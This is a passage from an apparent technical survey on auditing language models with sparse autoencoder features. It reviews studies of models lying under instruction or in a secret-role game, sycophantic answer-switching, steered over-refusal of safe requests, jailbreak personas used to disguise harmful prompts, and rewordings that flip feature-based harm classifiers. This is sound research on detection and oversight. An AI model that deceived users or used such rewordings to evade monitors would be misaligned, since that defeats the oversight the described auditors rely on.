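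Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, compared prompts instead of searching labels. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B factual statements, such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan", and asked whether each was true or false. One prompt told the model to be truthful, another was neutral, and a third told it that it was a dishonest assistant and must answer incorrectly. Both models mostly obeyed. On simple statements, the deceptive prompt cut Llama's accuracy from 97% to 10% and Gemma's from 98% to 16%.

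The researchers recorded the activation just before the answer at every layer. Their dictionaries had about 128,000 features per layer for Llama and 16,384 for Gemma. In Llama, the truthful and neutral prompts produced nearly the same average feature values, with a cosine similarity above 0.95 at every layer. The deceptive prompt changed the values much more, especially between layers 10 and 16.

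They then ranked Llama's features by the gap between truthful and deceptive prompts and plotted the top two at three layers. They found a feature at layer 16 that fired almost only under the truthful instruction, and one at layer 32 that fired almost only under the deceptive instruction. For an auditor, the warning sign would be the layer 16 feature not firing, but someone searching labels for "deception" would be unlikely to find that feature.

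These features separate the two kinds of instruction very well, but they may not detect lying. Only the deceptive prompt contains the words "dishonest", "deceptive" and "incorrectly", so a feature that responded only to being told to lie would produce the same plots.

The experiment contains cases that could settle this. Llama gave the correct answer to 10% of the simple statements under the deceptive prompt. It knew nearly all of these facts, so it had probably failed to follow the instruction in most of those cases. If the feature at layer 32 fires as strongly on these correct answers as on the lies, it is tracking the instruction. Long and colleagues don't report this comparison, and they didn't steer any of the features. They saw a similar separation on a second set of varied statements, but they used the same instructions.

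In another experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues gave a Llama model 149 prompts that tempted it to trade on inside information, and compared feature values between the prompts where it traded and those where it refused. The features that differed most had labels such as "Quantity fields in structured data" and "Financial trading transactions". These labels describe a trade order, so the features may show whether the model traded, not whether it was dishonest.

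### Why the labelled features may have stayed silent

DeLeeuw and colleagues suspect that the labels are poor, or that no single feature captures strategic deception. Steering a feature labelled for linking words produced confessions, while steering features labelled for deception had little effect, which gives the first explanation some support. If the labels are the problem, the dictionary might contain a useful feature under another name. Comparing lying and honest speeches in the game could reveal it.

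The labels may also be accurate but describe text about lying. A feature can fire on such text but not when the model deceives someone, as with the "treacherous turns" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. This seems the most likely explanation for at least two of the features, which are labelled for political speech and news reports. A speech in which a model falsely claims to be a Liberal doesn't mention lying and reads just like an honest speech.

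The prompt can be used to test this, because it includes a rule that deception in official speeches violates the constitution. A general feature for text about deception should fire on that rule, even if it doesn't fire during the model's own speech. If the "deception and betrayal" feature doesn't fire on the rule either, its label is probably wrong or too broad. DeLeeuw and colleagues don't report which parts of the transcript activated each feature.

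Absorption could also explain why these features don't fire. A more specific feature, perhaps one for denying membership of a group, might be firing in these cases instead of a general deception feature. This is possible, since Chanin and colleagues found absorption in dictionaries of this size. But absorption requires a general feature that fires on the model's other lies, and nobody has shown that any of these four features does. An auditor would first have to show that, then look for another feature that is active during the game lies and points in the direction of a deception probe.

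The dictionary may have no feature for this kind of lie. Under the frequency rule, a dictionary with 16,000 alive features has an even chance of containing a feature for a concept that appears about once in 16,000 tokens. Lying in general may be that common, but a speaker concealing a role from other players is surely much rarer. The features that Long and colleagues found don't rule this out, because being instructed to answer incorrectly is very different from concealing a role, and their detailed plots come from a Llama dictionary eight times as wide.

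The model might also represent the speech as playing a part rather than as deception, since it was told to play a game in which bluffing is normal. In that case a deception feature should not fire, and no change in width or L0 would make it fire. Testing the model when it deceives its own user outside a game would help to distinguish this possibility from a fault in the dictionary.

### Refusal features and the cost of steering them

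Refusal is easier to study because the model's answer shows whether it refused. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues looked for refusal features in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. They trained dictionaries at every sixth layer and chose the one at layer 6 because it reconstructed the activations best. It is a TopK dictionary of 24,576 features, with *k* set to 32.

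They began with a single reply, in which the model refused to write a manual on making a Molotov cocktail, and kept the 52 features that fired on at least two of its tokens. They then fixed each feature at 12 and measured how often the model refused 250 requests from WildGuard, a collection of safe and unsafe prompts. Only eight of the 52 raised the refusal rate for unsafe requests from 58% to 64% or more. One of the others made the model talk about Western philosophy. A feature active during a refusal therefore often has little to do with refusing.

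The table shows the effects of steering the two best features, separately and together. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with four options per question, and GSM8K is a set of school maths problems.

| Feature and forced value | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58% | 6% | 69% | 83% |
| 22373 at 10 | 91% | 41% | 59% | 70% |
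| 22373 at 12 | 96% | 68% | 36% | 36% |
| 20528 at 12 | 79% | 19% | 58% | 77% |
| Both at 12 | 99% | 90% | 26% | 8% |

Either feature could make the model refuse more, but with both set to 12, its MMLU score fell to about chance. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the answers to the ability tests, so refusals don't explain the drop. Running the model through the dictionary without steering barely changed its scores, so reconstruction errors don't explain it either. Forcing the philosophy feature on did even more damage in some cases, so the problem seems to be steering itself rather than refusal features specifically.

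The strength of the steering also matters. Steering both features at a low strength of 4 cut the success rate of one kind of automated attack on the model from 54% to 13%. The MMLU score fell by only three points, and the GSM8K score rose slightly.

The WildGuard results may slightly overstate how well the chosen features work, because the 250 prompts used to select them came from the same test set. Long conversations that gradually lead the model towards a harmful answer provide a more independent check. With feature 22373 set to 12, the average success rate of these attacks over five topics fell from 56% to 33%.

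The researchers repeated the search in Llama 3.1 8B, again at layer 6, and again picked two features. The better of the two raised refusals of unsafe requests from 60% to 80%, while refusals of safe ones rose from 3% to 12%. The GSM8K score fell from 79% to 61%.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, used a similar method on two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. They chose a layer by comparing the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. They then took one example of a refusal, kept the features active on at least five of its tokens, and selected the one most effective for steering. This gave one feature per model, at layer 18 in the 1.7B model and layer 19 in the 4B model.

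Steering the 4B model's feature raised refusals of unsafe requests from 69% to 95% on XSTest, a set of prompts designed to catch models that refuse too much, but it also raised refusals of safe requests from 3% to 52%. On WildGuard, refusals of unsafe requests rose less, from 41% to 55%. The smaller model's feature had weaker effects on both safe and unsafe requests. He and colleagues didn't measure general ability, so their results don't show whether steering reduced it as much as in Phi-3 Mini.

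They also counted any reply containing a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI" as a refusal. This may overstate the effect, because a model can start with such a phrase and then answer the question anyway.

In all four of these dictionaries, one feature was enough to make a model refuse more often. The number needed depends partly on the dictionary, as Kissane and colleagues showed by comparing chat data with ordinary text. It also depends on the task, since a feature that can cause refusals might not fire on every refusal the model makes by itself. Neither O'Brien and colleagues nor He and colleagues measured what share of those refusals the feature fires on.

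### A refusal direction made of several features

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, November 2026) did measure how often individual features fire. It concerns a different kind of refusal, in which a model declines to answer because it doesn't know, rather than confabulating (giving a confident but wrong answer). Given 784 factual questions, Qwen3-1.7B answered 235 correctly and 402 incorrectly, and refused 147.

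Kazei trained a linear probe to distinguish refusals from wrong answers using the activation on the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. This gave a refusal direction, which he then tried to explain with a public dictionary of 32,768 features and an L0 of 50 at the model's last layer. He ranked the features in three ways:

- how strongly each one fires when the dictionary encodes the refusal direction itself;
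- how closely its decoder direction matches the refusal direction;
- how much more it fires before refusals than before wrong answers.

The result was a group of seven features for different aspects of a deferential style, including hedging, official language, polite phrasing, apology and the opening words of a refusal. Refusals in this model usually begin "As of my knowledge cutoff". Only the feature for the opening words ranked in the top eight on all three measures.

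Kazei gave only that feature a full causal test. He added the feature's direction to the activation on the last token of the prompt for 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly. At a high enough strength, the most likely next word became a refusal opening in all 30. In a smaller check, adding the apology feature's direction never made the model open with an apology. That feature had fired before 97% of refusals, so it seems to accompany refusing without causing these openings. The evidence for the other five features is only correlational.

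Even the feature for the opening words had a limited effect. Only about a third of the responses that began like a refusal ended as one, and in the rest the model went on to answer. Making the model start with the same words, without changing its activations, had the same result. The feature therefore controls how the response begins, and the rest follows from what the model has already written.

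As a refusal detector, this feature has perfect recall on these questions but poor precision. It fired before all 147 refusals, but also before about 197 (49%) of the 402 wrong answers. If an auditor treated any activation as a sign of refusal, only about 43% of the alarms in these two groups would be correct. These figures count any activation above zero, so requiring a stronger activation might improve precision.

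Kazei also searched all 32,768 features for one that marked a confabulation and found only features for topics, phrasing and answer format. The dictionary's reconstruction explained only half the variance in these activations, so some relevant information could be in the missing half. The dictionary also came from the base model, which had not been trained as an assistant. Kazei suggests another explanation, that the model answers by default whether or not it has the relevant fact. If so, a confabulation would have no distinct internal state for any dictionary to capture.

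### Tracking sycophancy through a model's reasoning

*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied whether step-by-step reasoning makes models less sycophantic. The researchers asked models about 6,000 questions with and without a hint, such as a user saying "I think the answer might be B" or a claim that a Stanford professor favoured B. A model counted as sycophantic if it switched to the suggested answer. Reasoning usually made switching less common, but in some cases the model used false facts or faulty calculations to justify the suggested answer.

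A supplementary analysis tracked sycophancy features in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The paper reports searching Neuronpedia for "sycophantic" and taking the 50 most closely related features for each model, but its lists contain only 33 different features for Llama, 29 for Qwen and 20 for Gemma. Many of these features have labels that have little to do with sycophancy.

| Model | Closer labels | More distant labels |
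|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | receiving compliments; favouring an idea or opinion | tragic; presidential; Democratic |
| Qwen2.5 7B | people pleasing; insincerity or flattery | politics; leadership; fierce |
| Gemma 2 9B | persuasion and influence | the word "follow"; pursuit or chasing; sports fans |

For each model, the researchers took 50 cases in which reasoning had corrected a sycophantic answer and 50 in which the final answer was sycophantic. They divided the reasoning in each case into 100 equal parts and measured how active the features were in each part. In the corrected cases, the features' activation was usually high early and fell sharply within the first half. In the sycophantic cases, the features stayed active for longer or became stronger towards the end.

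The pattern fits Feng and colleagues' main analysis, which tracked how the model's preference between the two answers changed as it reasoned, but it is weak evidence that the features detect sycophancy. The researchers rescaled each feature separately, so the plots show when a feature was most active but not whether it was more active in sycophantic cases overall. They also didn't compare the chosen features with randomly selected ones. Features for "tragic" and "presidential" contributed to the result, so an arbitrary set might have shown a similar decline. The researchers describe the feature analysis as illustrative, not as independent evidence.

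Their data would support a much better test. The model also answered the same questions without hints, so every switch to the suggested answer is a labelled case of sycophancy. An auditor could count how often Qwen's "people pleasing" feature fires when the model gives in to a hint and when it resists one. That would measure both recall and false alarms on thousands of examples.

### The dictionaries these studies used

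The table lists the dictionary behind each result. The sycophancy study doesn't state its widths, but the feature numbers it lists give a minimum.

| Study and behaviour | Model | Layer | Width | L0 | Settings varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeLeeuw and colleagues, lies in a game | Gemma 2, probably 9B | not stated | about 16,000 | not stated | none |
| The same, steering | Llama 3.3 70B | probably 50 | probably 65,000 | not stated | none |
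| The same, insider trading | Llama 8B and 70B | not stated for 8B; 50 for 70B | about 65,000 | not stated | none for the same model |
| Long and colleagues, instructed lies | Llama 3.1 8B | all | about 128,000 | not stated | layer |
| The same | Gemma 2 9B | all | 16,384 | not stated | layer |
| O'Brien and colleagues, refusal | Phi-3 Mini | 6 | 24,576 | 32 | layer, for reconstruction only |
| The same | Llama 3.1 8B | 6 | 8 times the activation's length | 32 | layer, for reconstruction only |
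| He and colleagues, refusal | Qwen3-1.7B | 18 | 16,000 or 65,000 | 80 or 160 | width, L0 and layer, for reconstruction only |
| The same | Qwen3-4B | 19 | about 16,000 | 80 | layer, for reconstruction only |
| Kazei, "I don't know" | Qwen3-1.7B | last | 32,768 | 50 | none |
| Feng and colleagues, sycophancy | Llama 3.1 8B | 19 | over 127,000 | not stated | none |
| The same | Qwen2.5 7B | 23 | over 108,000 | not stated | none |
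| The same | Gemma 2 9B | 20 | over 15,000 | not stated | none |

None of these studies tested whether a feature for deception, refusal or sycophancy survives a change in width or L0. He and colleagues came closest by training dictionaries for Qwen3-1.7B at two widths and two L0s. Doubling L0 from 80 to 160 made little difference to the variance explained but generally helped the model predict text from the reconstruction. They don't state which dictionary their refusal feature came from, and they didn't repeat the search in the others. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a larger dictionary might offer a more precise refusal feature with fewer side effects, but they left testing this to future work.

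Auditors could run some useful checks without training new dictionaries. If the game study did use Gemma 2 9B, they could run its lying transcripts through the Gemma dictionaries of Long and colleagues to see whether the features that respond to deceptive instructions also respond to those lies. They could also run harmful requests through Kazei's dictionary for Qwen3-1.7B to see whether the feature for "As of my knowledge cutoff" also fires before the model refuses on safety grounds.

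## Comparing groups of features with a linear probe

When no single feature detects a concept reliably, an auditor can train a classifier on several features and compare it with a linear probe trained on the model's raw activations. If the probe detects deception, for example, and the classifier doesn't, the activations contain the information, but the autoencoder has either lost it or spread it over many features.

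### Lost or scattered

A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation *x* by a weight and adds up the results. Since the activation is the dictionary's reconstruction (feature values $f_i$ times directions $d_i$) plus an error, *e*, the probe's score splits into a part for each feature and a part for the error:

$$w \cdot x = \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i) + w \cdot e + \text{constant}$$

Suppose the probe's score is always 10 points higher on deceptive answers than on honest ones. If one feature supplies 9 of those points every time, it is a good deception detector by itself. If 30 features supply 0.3 points each, the concept is spread across them, and a classifier needs many of them. If the reconstruction error supplies 9 points, the dictionary has lost most of what this probe relies on.

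The comparison favours the probe, because the probe learns from labelled examples and the dictionary was trained without any. The probe should do better on data like its training data, but it may do so by learning something irrelevant, such as how the deceptive examples are formatted. Testing on new kinds of data is fairer. There was some reason to expect features to do better than the probe on such data, since a classifier limited to a few meaningful features is less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

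### Harmful requests in new disguises

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested that expectation in 2025. They tried to detect harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, using the model's activations at layer 20. They counted a prompt as harmful if the user was asking for something harmful, even if a jailbreak (wording meant to get around the model's refusals) had gotten the model to comply.

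The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench with harmless instructions from Alpaca. The new data came from other sources: harmful requests from AdvBench, harmless prompts that look toxic and that models often refuse by mistake, and Google's chat data. There were 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 new examples.

The researchers also disguised many of the prompts. They added jailbreaks to harmful requests and made other requests harmless by asking the model only to process the text, for example to count its words. A detector that reacts only to words like "bomb" would raise false alarms on these harmless requests. Some disguises appeared only in the new data.

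| | In training | Only in the new data |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | the "AIM" persona; a role-play scene; a "cocky genius" persona; a machine-generated string of text | the "evil confidant" persona; a prompt by a jailbreaker known as Pliny |
| Harmless tasks | count the words; ignore one instruction in a list | repeat the text in capitals; find synonyms |

Each detector's score is its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one (random guessing would score 0.5). The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the new data.

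Single features did much worse and could not fit even the training set, though groups of features could. According to the summary of the results, about 20 features were needed, although in the detailed account five closed most of the gap. But the groups did distinctly worse on the new data, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Choosing the features by a different method gave similar results.

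Smith and colleagues suspected that the dictionaries had been trained on too little chat, since Gemma Scope's training text contained no replies from the model. Fine-tuning them on real chats closed about half the gap to the probe, in line with Kissane and colleagues' work on refusal. The best single feature then came close to the probe in some cases. Training from scratch on chats worked about as well. Neither resetting some features so that they could learn new concepts nor adding the harmful and harmless prompts to the training text made a clear difference. The researchers caution that their test may have been too noisy to tell these variants apart.

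They also trained probes on the reconstructions to see whether the dictionary had lost information. The table gives the drop in AUROC compared with a probe on the raw activations.

| Dictionary | Training data | Validation data | New data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chats | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.039 |

The loss is very small on data like the training set. On the new data, a probe on the original dictionary's reconstruction puts about 5% of harmful–harmless pairs in the wrong order, compared with about 0.1% for the raw probe. An auditor who checked the dictionary only on familiar data would have missed this. The result doesn't quite prove that the information is gone, because the probe may have learned a direction in the reconstruction that doesn't transfer to the new data. Training another probe on reconstructions of the new data would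 show whether the information is still there.

Smith and colleagues offer several explanations for why small groups of features failed. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, even in a perfect dictionary. The dictionary may represent the right concepts badly or lack some of them. It may also have features for accidental patterns that are just as good as its features for the real ones, in which case choosing a few features gives no protection. They guess that the cause is a mixture of these.

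The study provides little evidence about the settings an auditor has to choose. Chat fine-tuning helped the groups of features most in dictionaries with a low L0, and the researchers did not compare widths.

### Width and L0 across 113 tasks

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) did compare widths in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 classification tasks and the Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Most of the tasks are stand-ins for safety concepts, such as recognising front-page headlines or basketball players, but a few, such as detecting toxic comments, hate speech and fake news, are closer to an auditor's concerns. Two of the researchers, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also worked on the DeepMind study, so the studies are not entirely independent.

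For each task, the researchers ranked the features by how differently they fired on the two classes and trained a classifier on the top *k*. Averaged over all the tasks, width hardly mattered, though narrower dictionaries did very slightly better. A higher L0 and more features both helped. The researchers therefore used the highest available L0 at each of three widths (about 16,000, 131,000 and a million), with 16 or 128 features per classifier.

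This is probably the most useful result here for an auditor worried about width. Splitting can ruin a single feature as a detector, but a classifier with 16 features can combine the features that the original split into. The finding fits SAEBench, where width also made little difference to classification with a few features. But it is an average over mostly common concepts, and detecting a rare concept that a narrow dictionary doesn't represent at all could still depend heavily on width.

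Kantamneni and colleagues then tested whether feature-based classifiers would help a practitioner who already tries five standard methods on the raw activations and keeps whichever does best on validation data. Adding the feature-based classifiers to the options changed the choice on 14 of the 113 tasks and slightly lowered average performance on the test data.

They had expected features to help more under difficult conditions, so they cut the number of training examples to as few as two, reduced one class to as little as 5% of the examples, and flipped up to half the labels at random. On average, features gave no advantage in any of these conditions. The main results also held for Llama 3.1 8B, although they had only one dictionary for that model, with about 128,000 features and an L0 of 55.

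In eight tasks, the researchers tested the classifiers on new kinds of data, for example by translating the text or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Features again generalised worse than a simple probe. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99. This fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the prompts into French, because the feature didn't fire on the French phrase at all. They also asked a language model to discard features whose labels looked irrelevant to the task. This improved results on two of three tasks, but only a little compared with the drop on new data. So the main problem was that the relevant features were too narrow, not that the classifiers had picked irrelevant ones.

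These eight comparisons used a dictionary with 131,000 features and an L0 of 114. The researchers chose it because its features already had labels, but a dictionary with a higher L0 was available and might have narrowed the gap.

Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight dictionary designs, from the original ReLU to nested Matryoshka dictionaries, at a width of 16,000 on Gemma 2 2B. The newer designs scored slightly better, but the difference was well within the noise.

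### Prompts about biological weapons

An earlier experiment was more favourable to features. Bricken and colleagues trained classifiers to tell harmful prompts about biological weapons from harmless biology questions, using a small 18-layer model and Claude 3 Sonnet. They describe the work as preliminary, and they didn't vary width or L0.

Features did about as well as raw activations, and slightly better on synthetic prompts. This advantage disappeared when the researchers used only the last token instead of each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt. On prompts written by people, raw activations did slightly better for Claude 3 Sonnet.

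The best result for features came from prompts that the researchers had translated into other languages, such as Korean and Hebrew, or rewritten in a computer encoding. The feature-based classifier had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for raw activations. Two differences between the tests may explain why this seems to contradict the "living room" result. Bricken and colleagues' classifier could use many features at once, so if one feature fails in French, another may still fire. Also, 90% of the extra training mix for its dictionary was about biology.

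Kantamneni and colleagues think the features' overall advantage came from a weak comparison. Bricken and colleagues had taken the highest value of each feature, and had done the same for each number in the raw activations. This makes sense for features, which have individual meanings, but much less sense for raw activations, where concepts are spread over many numbers. On 60 of their own tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues measured how often features did better than raw activations as they made the comparison fairer.

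| Features read from | Raw-activation probe reads from | Tasks on which features win |
|---|---|---|
| last token | last token | 2.2% |
| whole prompt | last token | 19.6% |
| last token or whole prompt, whichever validates better | the same choice, using a probe that learns which tokens to attend to | 8.7% |

More than half of the apparent gain from reading the whole prompt therefore disappeared when the probe could read it too. Kantamneni and colleagues couldn't test the biology prompts, so these may be among the minority of tasks on which features outperform the probe.

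Bricken and colleagues also trained a classifier on the error *e* alone, the part of the activation that the features don't explain. It did about as well as one trained on the features. They suggest that the L1 penalty makes every feature's value too small, so a little of each feature remains in the error. The same information can therefore be in both the features and the error. An auditor who finds a concept in the error with a probe has to check that a classifier trained on the features does worse before concluding that the dictionary has lost the concept.

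### Lies and flattery

For deception, the gap between features and probes depends heavily on how researchers choose the features. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) built lie detectors for Llama 3.1 8B using DolusChat, their collection of 65,000 pairs of truthful and deceptive answers. In one example, the system prompt describes an app that recommended unsuitable content to children. When the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened, the truthful answer admits this and the deceptive one denies it.

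The feature-based detector used 1,598 features whose labels contained words related to deception. These words ranged from "deceit" and "mislead" to "proof", "witness" and "juggle". The detector received each feature's highest, lowest and average values over the answer. The comparison probe read only the last token, from the model's middle layer.

With 3,250 labelled examples, the feature-based detector had an AUROC of 0.903 and the probe 0.993. This means a random lie scored lower than a random truthful answer 9.7% of the time with features, about 14 times as often as with the probe (0.7%). The probe was still much better with only 300 examples, although Cundy and Gleave had thought that features chosen for their connection to deception might have an advantage when labels were scarce.

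This result is further evidence against searching for features by label, which already looked doubtful because the four deception features were mostly dormant in the secret-roles game. It is weaker evidence about dictionaries as a whole, because the detector could use only features whose labels contained the right words. The lies also came from other language models, so Llama was reading them rather than telling them.

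In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained detectors on all of the features, about 131,000, in a Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 31 of Gemma 2 27B, using 1,000 examples from DolusChat. They tested the detectors on four kinds of model-generated lies from the Liars' Bench benchmark. The table gives the AUROC of a simple linear classifier in each case. The last two columns come from classifiers trained on half of each test set and tested on the other half. These classifiers use the model's activations after a follow-up question about whether its answer was deceptive.

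| Lie | Raw, trained on DolusChat | Features, trained on DolusChat | Raw, trained on the same kind of lie | Features, trained on the same kind of lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims a false identity, such as being human | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Denies knowing the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Gives a wrong answer to a question about hazardous knowledge | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
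| Denies knowing how to do something hazardous | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

Detectors using features and those using raw activations performed similarly, mostly because both failed. On three of the four kinds of lies, detectors trained on DolusChat were close to guessing or worse. A score of 0.35 means the detector usually rated lies as more honest than truthful answers. Moustafa and colleagues think the detectors learned a direction for plain factual lies that points the opposite way when a model denies hazardous knowledge.

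The results in the right-hand columns suggest that the dictionary wasn't the main problem. When the classifiers were trained on the same kind of lie they were tested on, both improved a great deal, and the one using features did about as well as the one using raw activations. The follow-up question also changed which activations they used, so better training examples may not explain all of the improvement. But these results give no sign that this dictionary discards much information about deception that a linear probe could use.

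Detectors with similar AUROCs can differ in recall. At the default threshold, the feature-based detector trained on DolusChat caught fewer lies of all four kinds than the detector that used raw activations. It caught 86% of the false claims about identity, compared with 93% for raw activations, and 13% of the denials of hazardous knowledge, compared with 32%. Adjusting the threshold might close this gap, but it would produce more false alarms. The study didn't test whether the differences were statistically significant, and it used only one dictionary.

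There is less evidence on sycophancy. O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Bad Neurons*, trained classifiers on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, combining features from several layers. Classifiers trained on raw activations were 100% accurate, while those trained on features were 93% to 100% accurate, depending on the dataset and random seed. With 400 test examples, the 95% confidence interval for the lowest accuracy is 90.5% to 95.5%.

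The same paper elsewhere gives about 80% for features and 60% for raw activations, and doesn't reconcile the two sets of numbers. Even the higher figures may be weak evidence about sycophancy. To produce a sycophantic answer, the researchers inserted a false belief into the question, such as an expert panel's view that a group of German Expressionist painters were Impressionists. A classifier could score perfectly by detecting that the user had stated an opinion, whether or not the model agreed with it. All the test examples were also of the same kind as the training examples, and the DeepMind study found that weaknesses in a dictionary barely show on such examples.

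### When someone rewords the request

A feature-based classifier can also become unreliable when only the presentation of a request changes. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) studied this with 1,000 prompts and 27 dictionaries for eight language models. They added irrelevant context, wrapped the prompt in a different format, or made small edits to its punctuation and wording. In every dictionary, changes to the context or format shifted the features more than small edits did.

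The researchers identified the features responsible by comparing each feature's value before and after five changes of the same type. They chose features that moved a lot, and in the same direction at least four times out of five. Most of these also moved in the same direction under variations that hadn't been used to choose them. The shifts are therefore mostly systematic, and an auditor could measure them in advance.

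Mei and Ma then trained one feature-based classifier of harmful prompts for Gemma 3 4B and another for Llama 3.1 8B, and tested both on reworded prompts without retraining. AUROC stayed above 0.90 under every type of rewording, but between 4.2% and 9.5% of the classifiers' decisions changed.

A classifier's decisions can change while its AUROC stays the same, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a classifier flags anything above zero, and two harmful prompts score 3 and 0.5 while two harmless ones score −2 and −4. If a new format lowers every score by 1, the order is the same and the AUROC is still perfect, but the second harmful prompt now scores −0.5 and is not flagged. An auditor who relies on a fixed threshold should therefore check both the AUROC and how many decisions change.

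Since the classifier is linear, the change in its score is a sum over features, where $v_i$ is the classifier's weight for feature *i*:

$$\Delta\,\text{score} = \sum_i v_i\,\Delta f_i$$

A feature's effect on the score depends on both its weight and how far its value moves. On average, the features that Mei and Ma picked for how far they moved contributed about twice as much to the change in score as the features with the largest weights. Resetting about 20 of the features they picked to their original values corrected 72% of the errors on reworded prompts, although the classifiers used 415 features for Gemma and 862 for Llama. Someone who inspected only the most heavily weighted features would have missed much of the problem.

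The main results don't include a raw-activation probe tested on the same reworded prompts. Rewording changes the activations themselves, so a probe's decisions might change just as often. The 27 dictionaries also come from different models and layers, so the study can't show whether a wider or denser dictionary would be more stable. An auditor could test both questions by running the same reworded prompts through a probe and several dictionaries for one model.

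### Finding what nobody has labelled

Defenders of dictionaries reply that dictionaries were never mainly meant for detecting known concepts. A probe needs labelled examples, so it can find only what someone has thought to look for. According to the commentary *i am the golden gate bridge*, *Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that researchers need to train a dictionary only once per model and can then search it with little effort for anything, including things they didn't expect.

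In a debate started by the DeepMind results, Tom McGrath argued that learning without labels is the only way to discover something new. Nanda agreed that discovery remained promising, but said people had also hoped for a complete set of clean concepts, and that the harmful-intent study tested this hope. He thought a large gap between features and a probe meant the dictionary had failed to find the right concepts, either because the dictionary was poor or because harmful intent isn't a concept the model uses.

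Marks disagreed that the study tested this. He argued that it tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few meaningful concepts. Even with a perfect dictionary, a classifier restricted to a few features might not generalise any better than an ordinary probe.

This is a good objection to drawing conclusions from the small groups of features, but it doesn't explain the results for the reconstructions. A perfect dictionary would leave no error, so a probe on its reconstruction would do as well as one on the raw activations. The drop of 0.04 to 0.05 on new data is therefore evidence of a shortcoming in these dictionaries.

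Another participant in the discussion suggested that a dictionary might contain the model's own concept of harmful intent, which differs slightly from the benchmark's. A probe trained on the benchmark's labels would then score higher because it matches the benchmark, even though the feature would describe the model better. Predicting what the model does next, such as whether it will refuse, would be a fairer test of the dictionary.

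Several of these studies did discover things that nobody had been looking for:

- Smith and colleagues noticed that one of their best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless examples contained questions.
- Bricken and colleagues found a feature for instructions about academic formatting, which their classifier treated as a sign of harmlessness because of a quirk in the synthetic prompts.
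- Kantamneni and colleagues found a punctuation feature that separated human from AI-written text, because the AI text in that dataset more often ended with a full stop.
- They also found a feature for ungrammatical text that disagreed with many labels in a well-known grammar dataset. A majority vote of three language models judged 25% of a sample of the labels to be wrong.

Smith and colleagues removed the flaws they found before running their comparison. The linear probe might otherwise have learned those flaws and done worse on new data, so their results slightly understate what the dictionary contributed.

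But Kantamneni and colleagues later found both dataset problems with ordinary probes, without needing features. To find the punctuation problem, they ran the probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and looked at where it responded most strongly. For the grammar dataset, they read the sentences on which the probe most confidently disagreed with the label. Dictionaries still have practical advantages, because many of their features already have labels and a dictionary can separate patterns that a probe would combine into one score. The grammar feature was also more accurate than the probe on the mislabelled sentences, presumably because the probe was trained on the wrong labels.

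All four discoveries were about datasets, and in each case the researchers began with labelled examples of something else. The discoveries support the claim that dictionaries help people notice unexpected patterns, but they don't show that a dictionary can reveal an unexpected form of deception in a model, which is what an auditor would most like it to do.

Marks puts more weight on a third use, in which people know what they want to separate but can't get examples that separate it. For example, they may want to distinguish a model saying what it believes from a model saying what the user believes. Where the two beliefs agree, the answers are identical, so a probe trained on labeled answers could learn either one. Someone who understood the features could remove those that track the user's opinion and keep the rest. Marks and colleagues had done something similar by removing gender-related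 features from a classifier of professions, without any labels for gender. Marks acknowledges that deleting gendered words also worked well in that case, so the task was easier than it had seemed. Another participant doubted that the problem would arise often if people put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

Discovery and this kind of editing both depend on features that a person can recognise, so they are probably more sensitive to width and L0 than group classification is. A classifier can combine fragments of a concept that a person browsing the dictionary might not realise belong together. The finding that width hardly matters for classification therefore doesn't apply to the search for unknown dangers. None of these studies measured how many unexpected problems people find with dictionaries of different sizes.

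## Repeating the test on other dictionaries and reporting a negative result

An auditor can follow one concept across dictionaries of different widths and L0s, which the studies of deception, refusal and sycophancy features didn't do. The auditor needs public dictionaries and labelled cases, and mostly won't have to train anything larger than a linear classifier.

### Fixing the cases and the false-alarm rate

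The auditor first collects examples of the concept and similar examples without it. For deception, these might be 600 deceptive transcripts and 3,000 honest ones on the same subjects and in the same format. The auditor also sorts the deceptive transcripts by type, such as hiding an error or falsely claiming to have finished a task, because absorption can stop a feature from firing on one type while it still fires on the others. The auditor uses a third of the examples to choose features, a third to set thresholds, and a third to measure recall.

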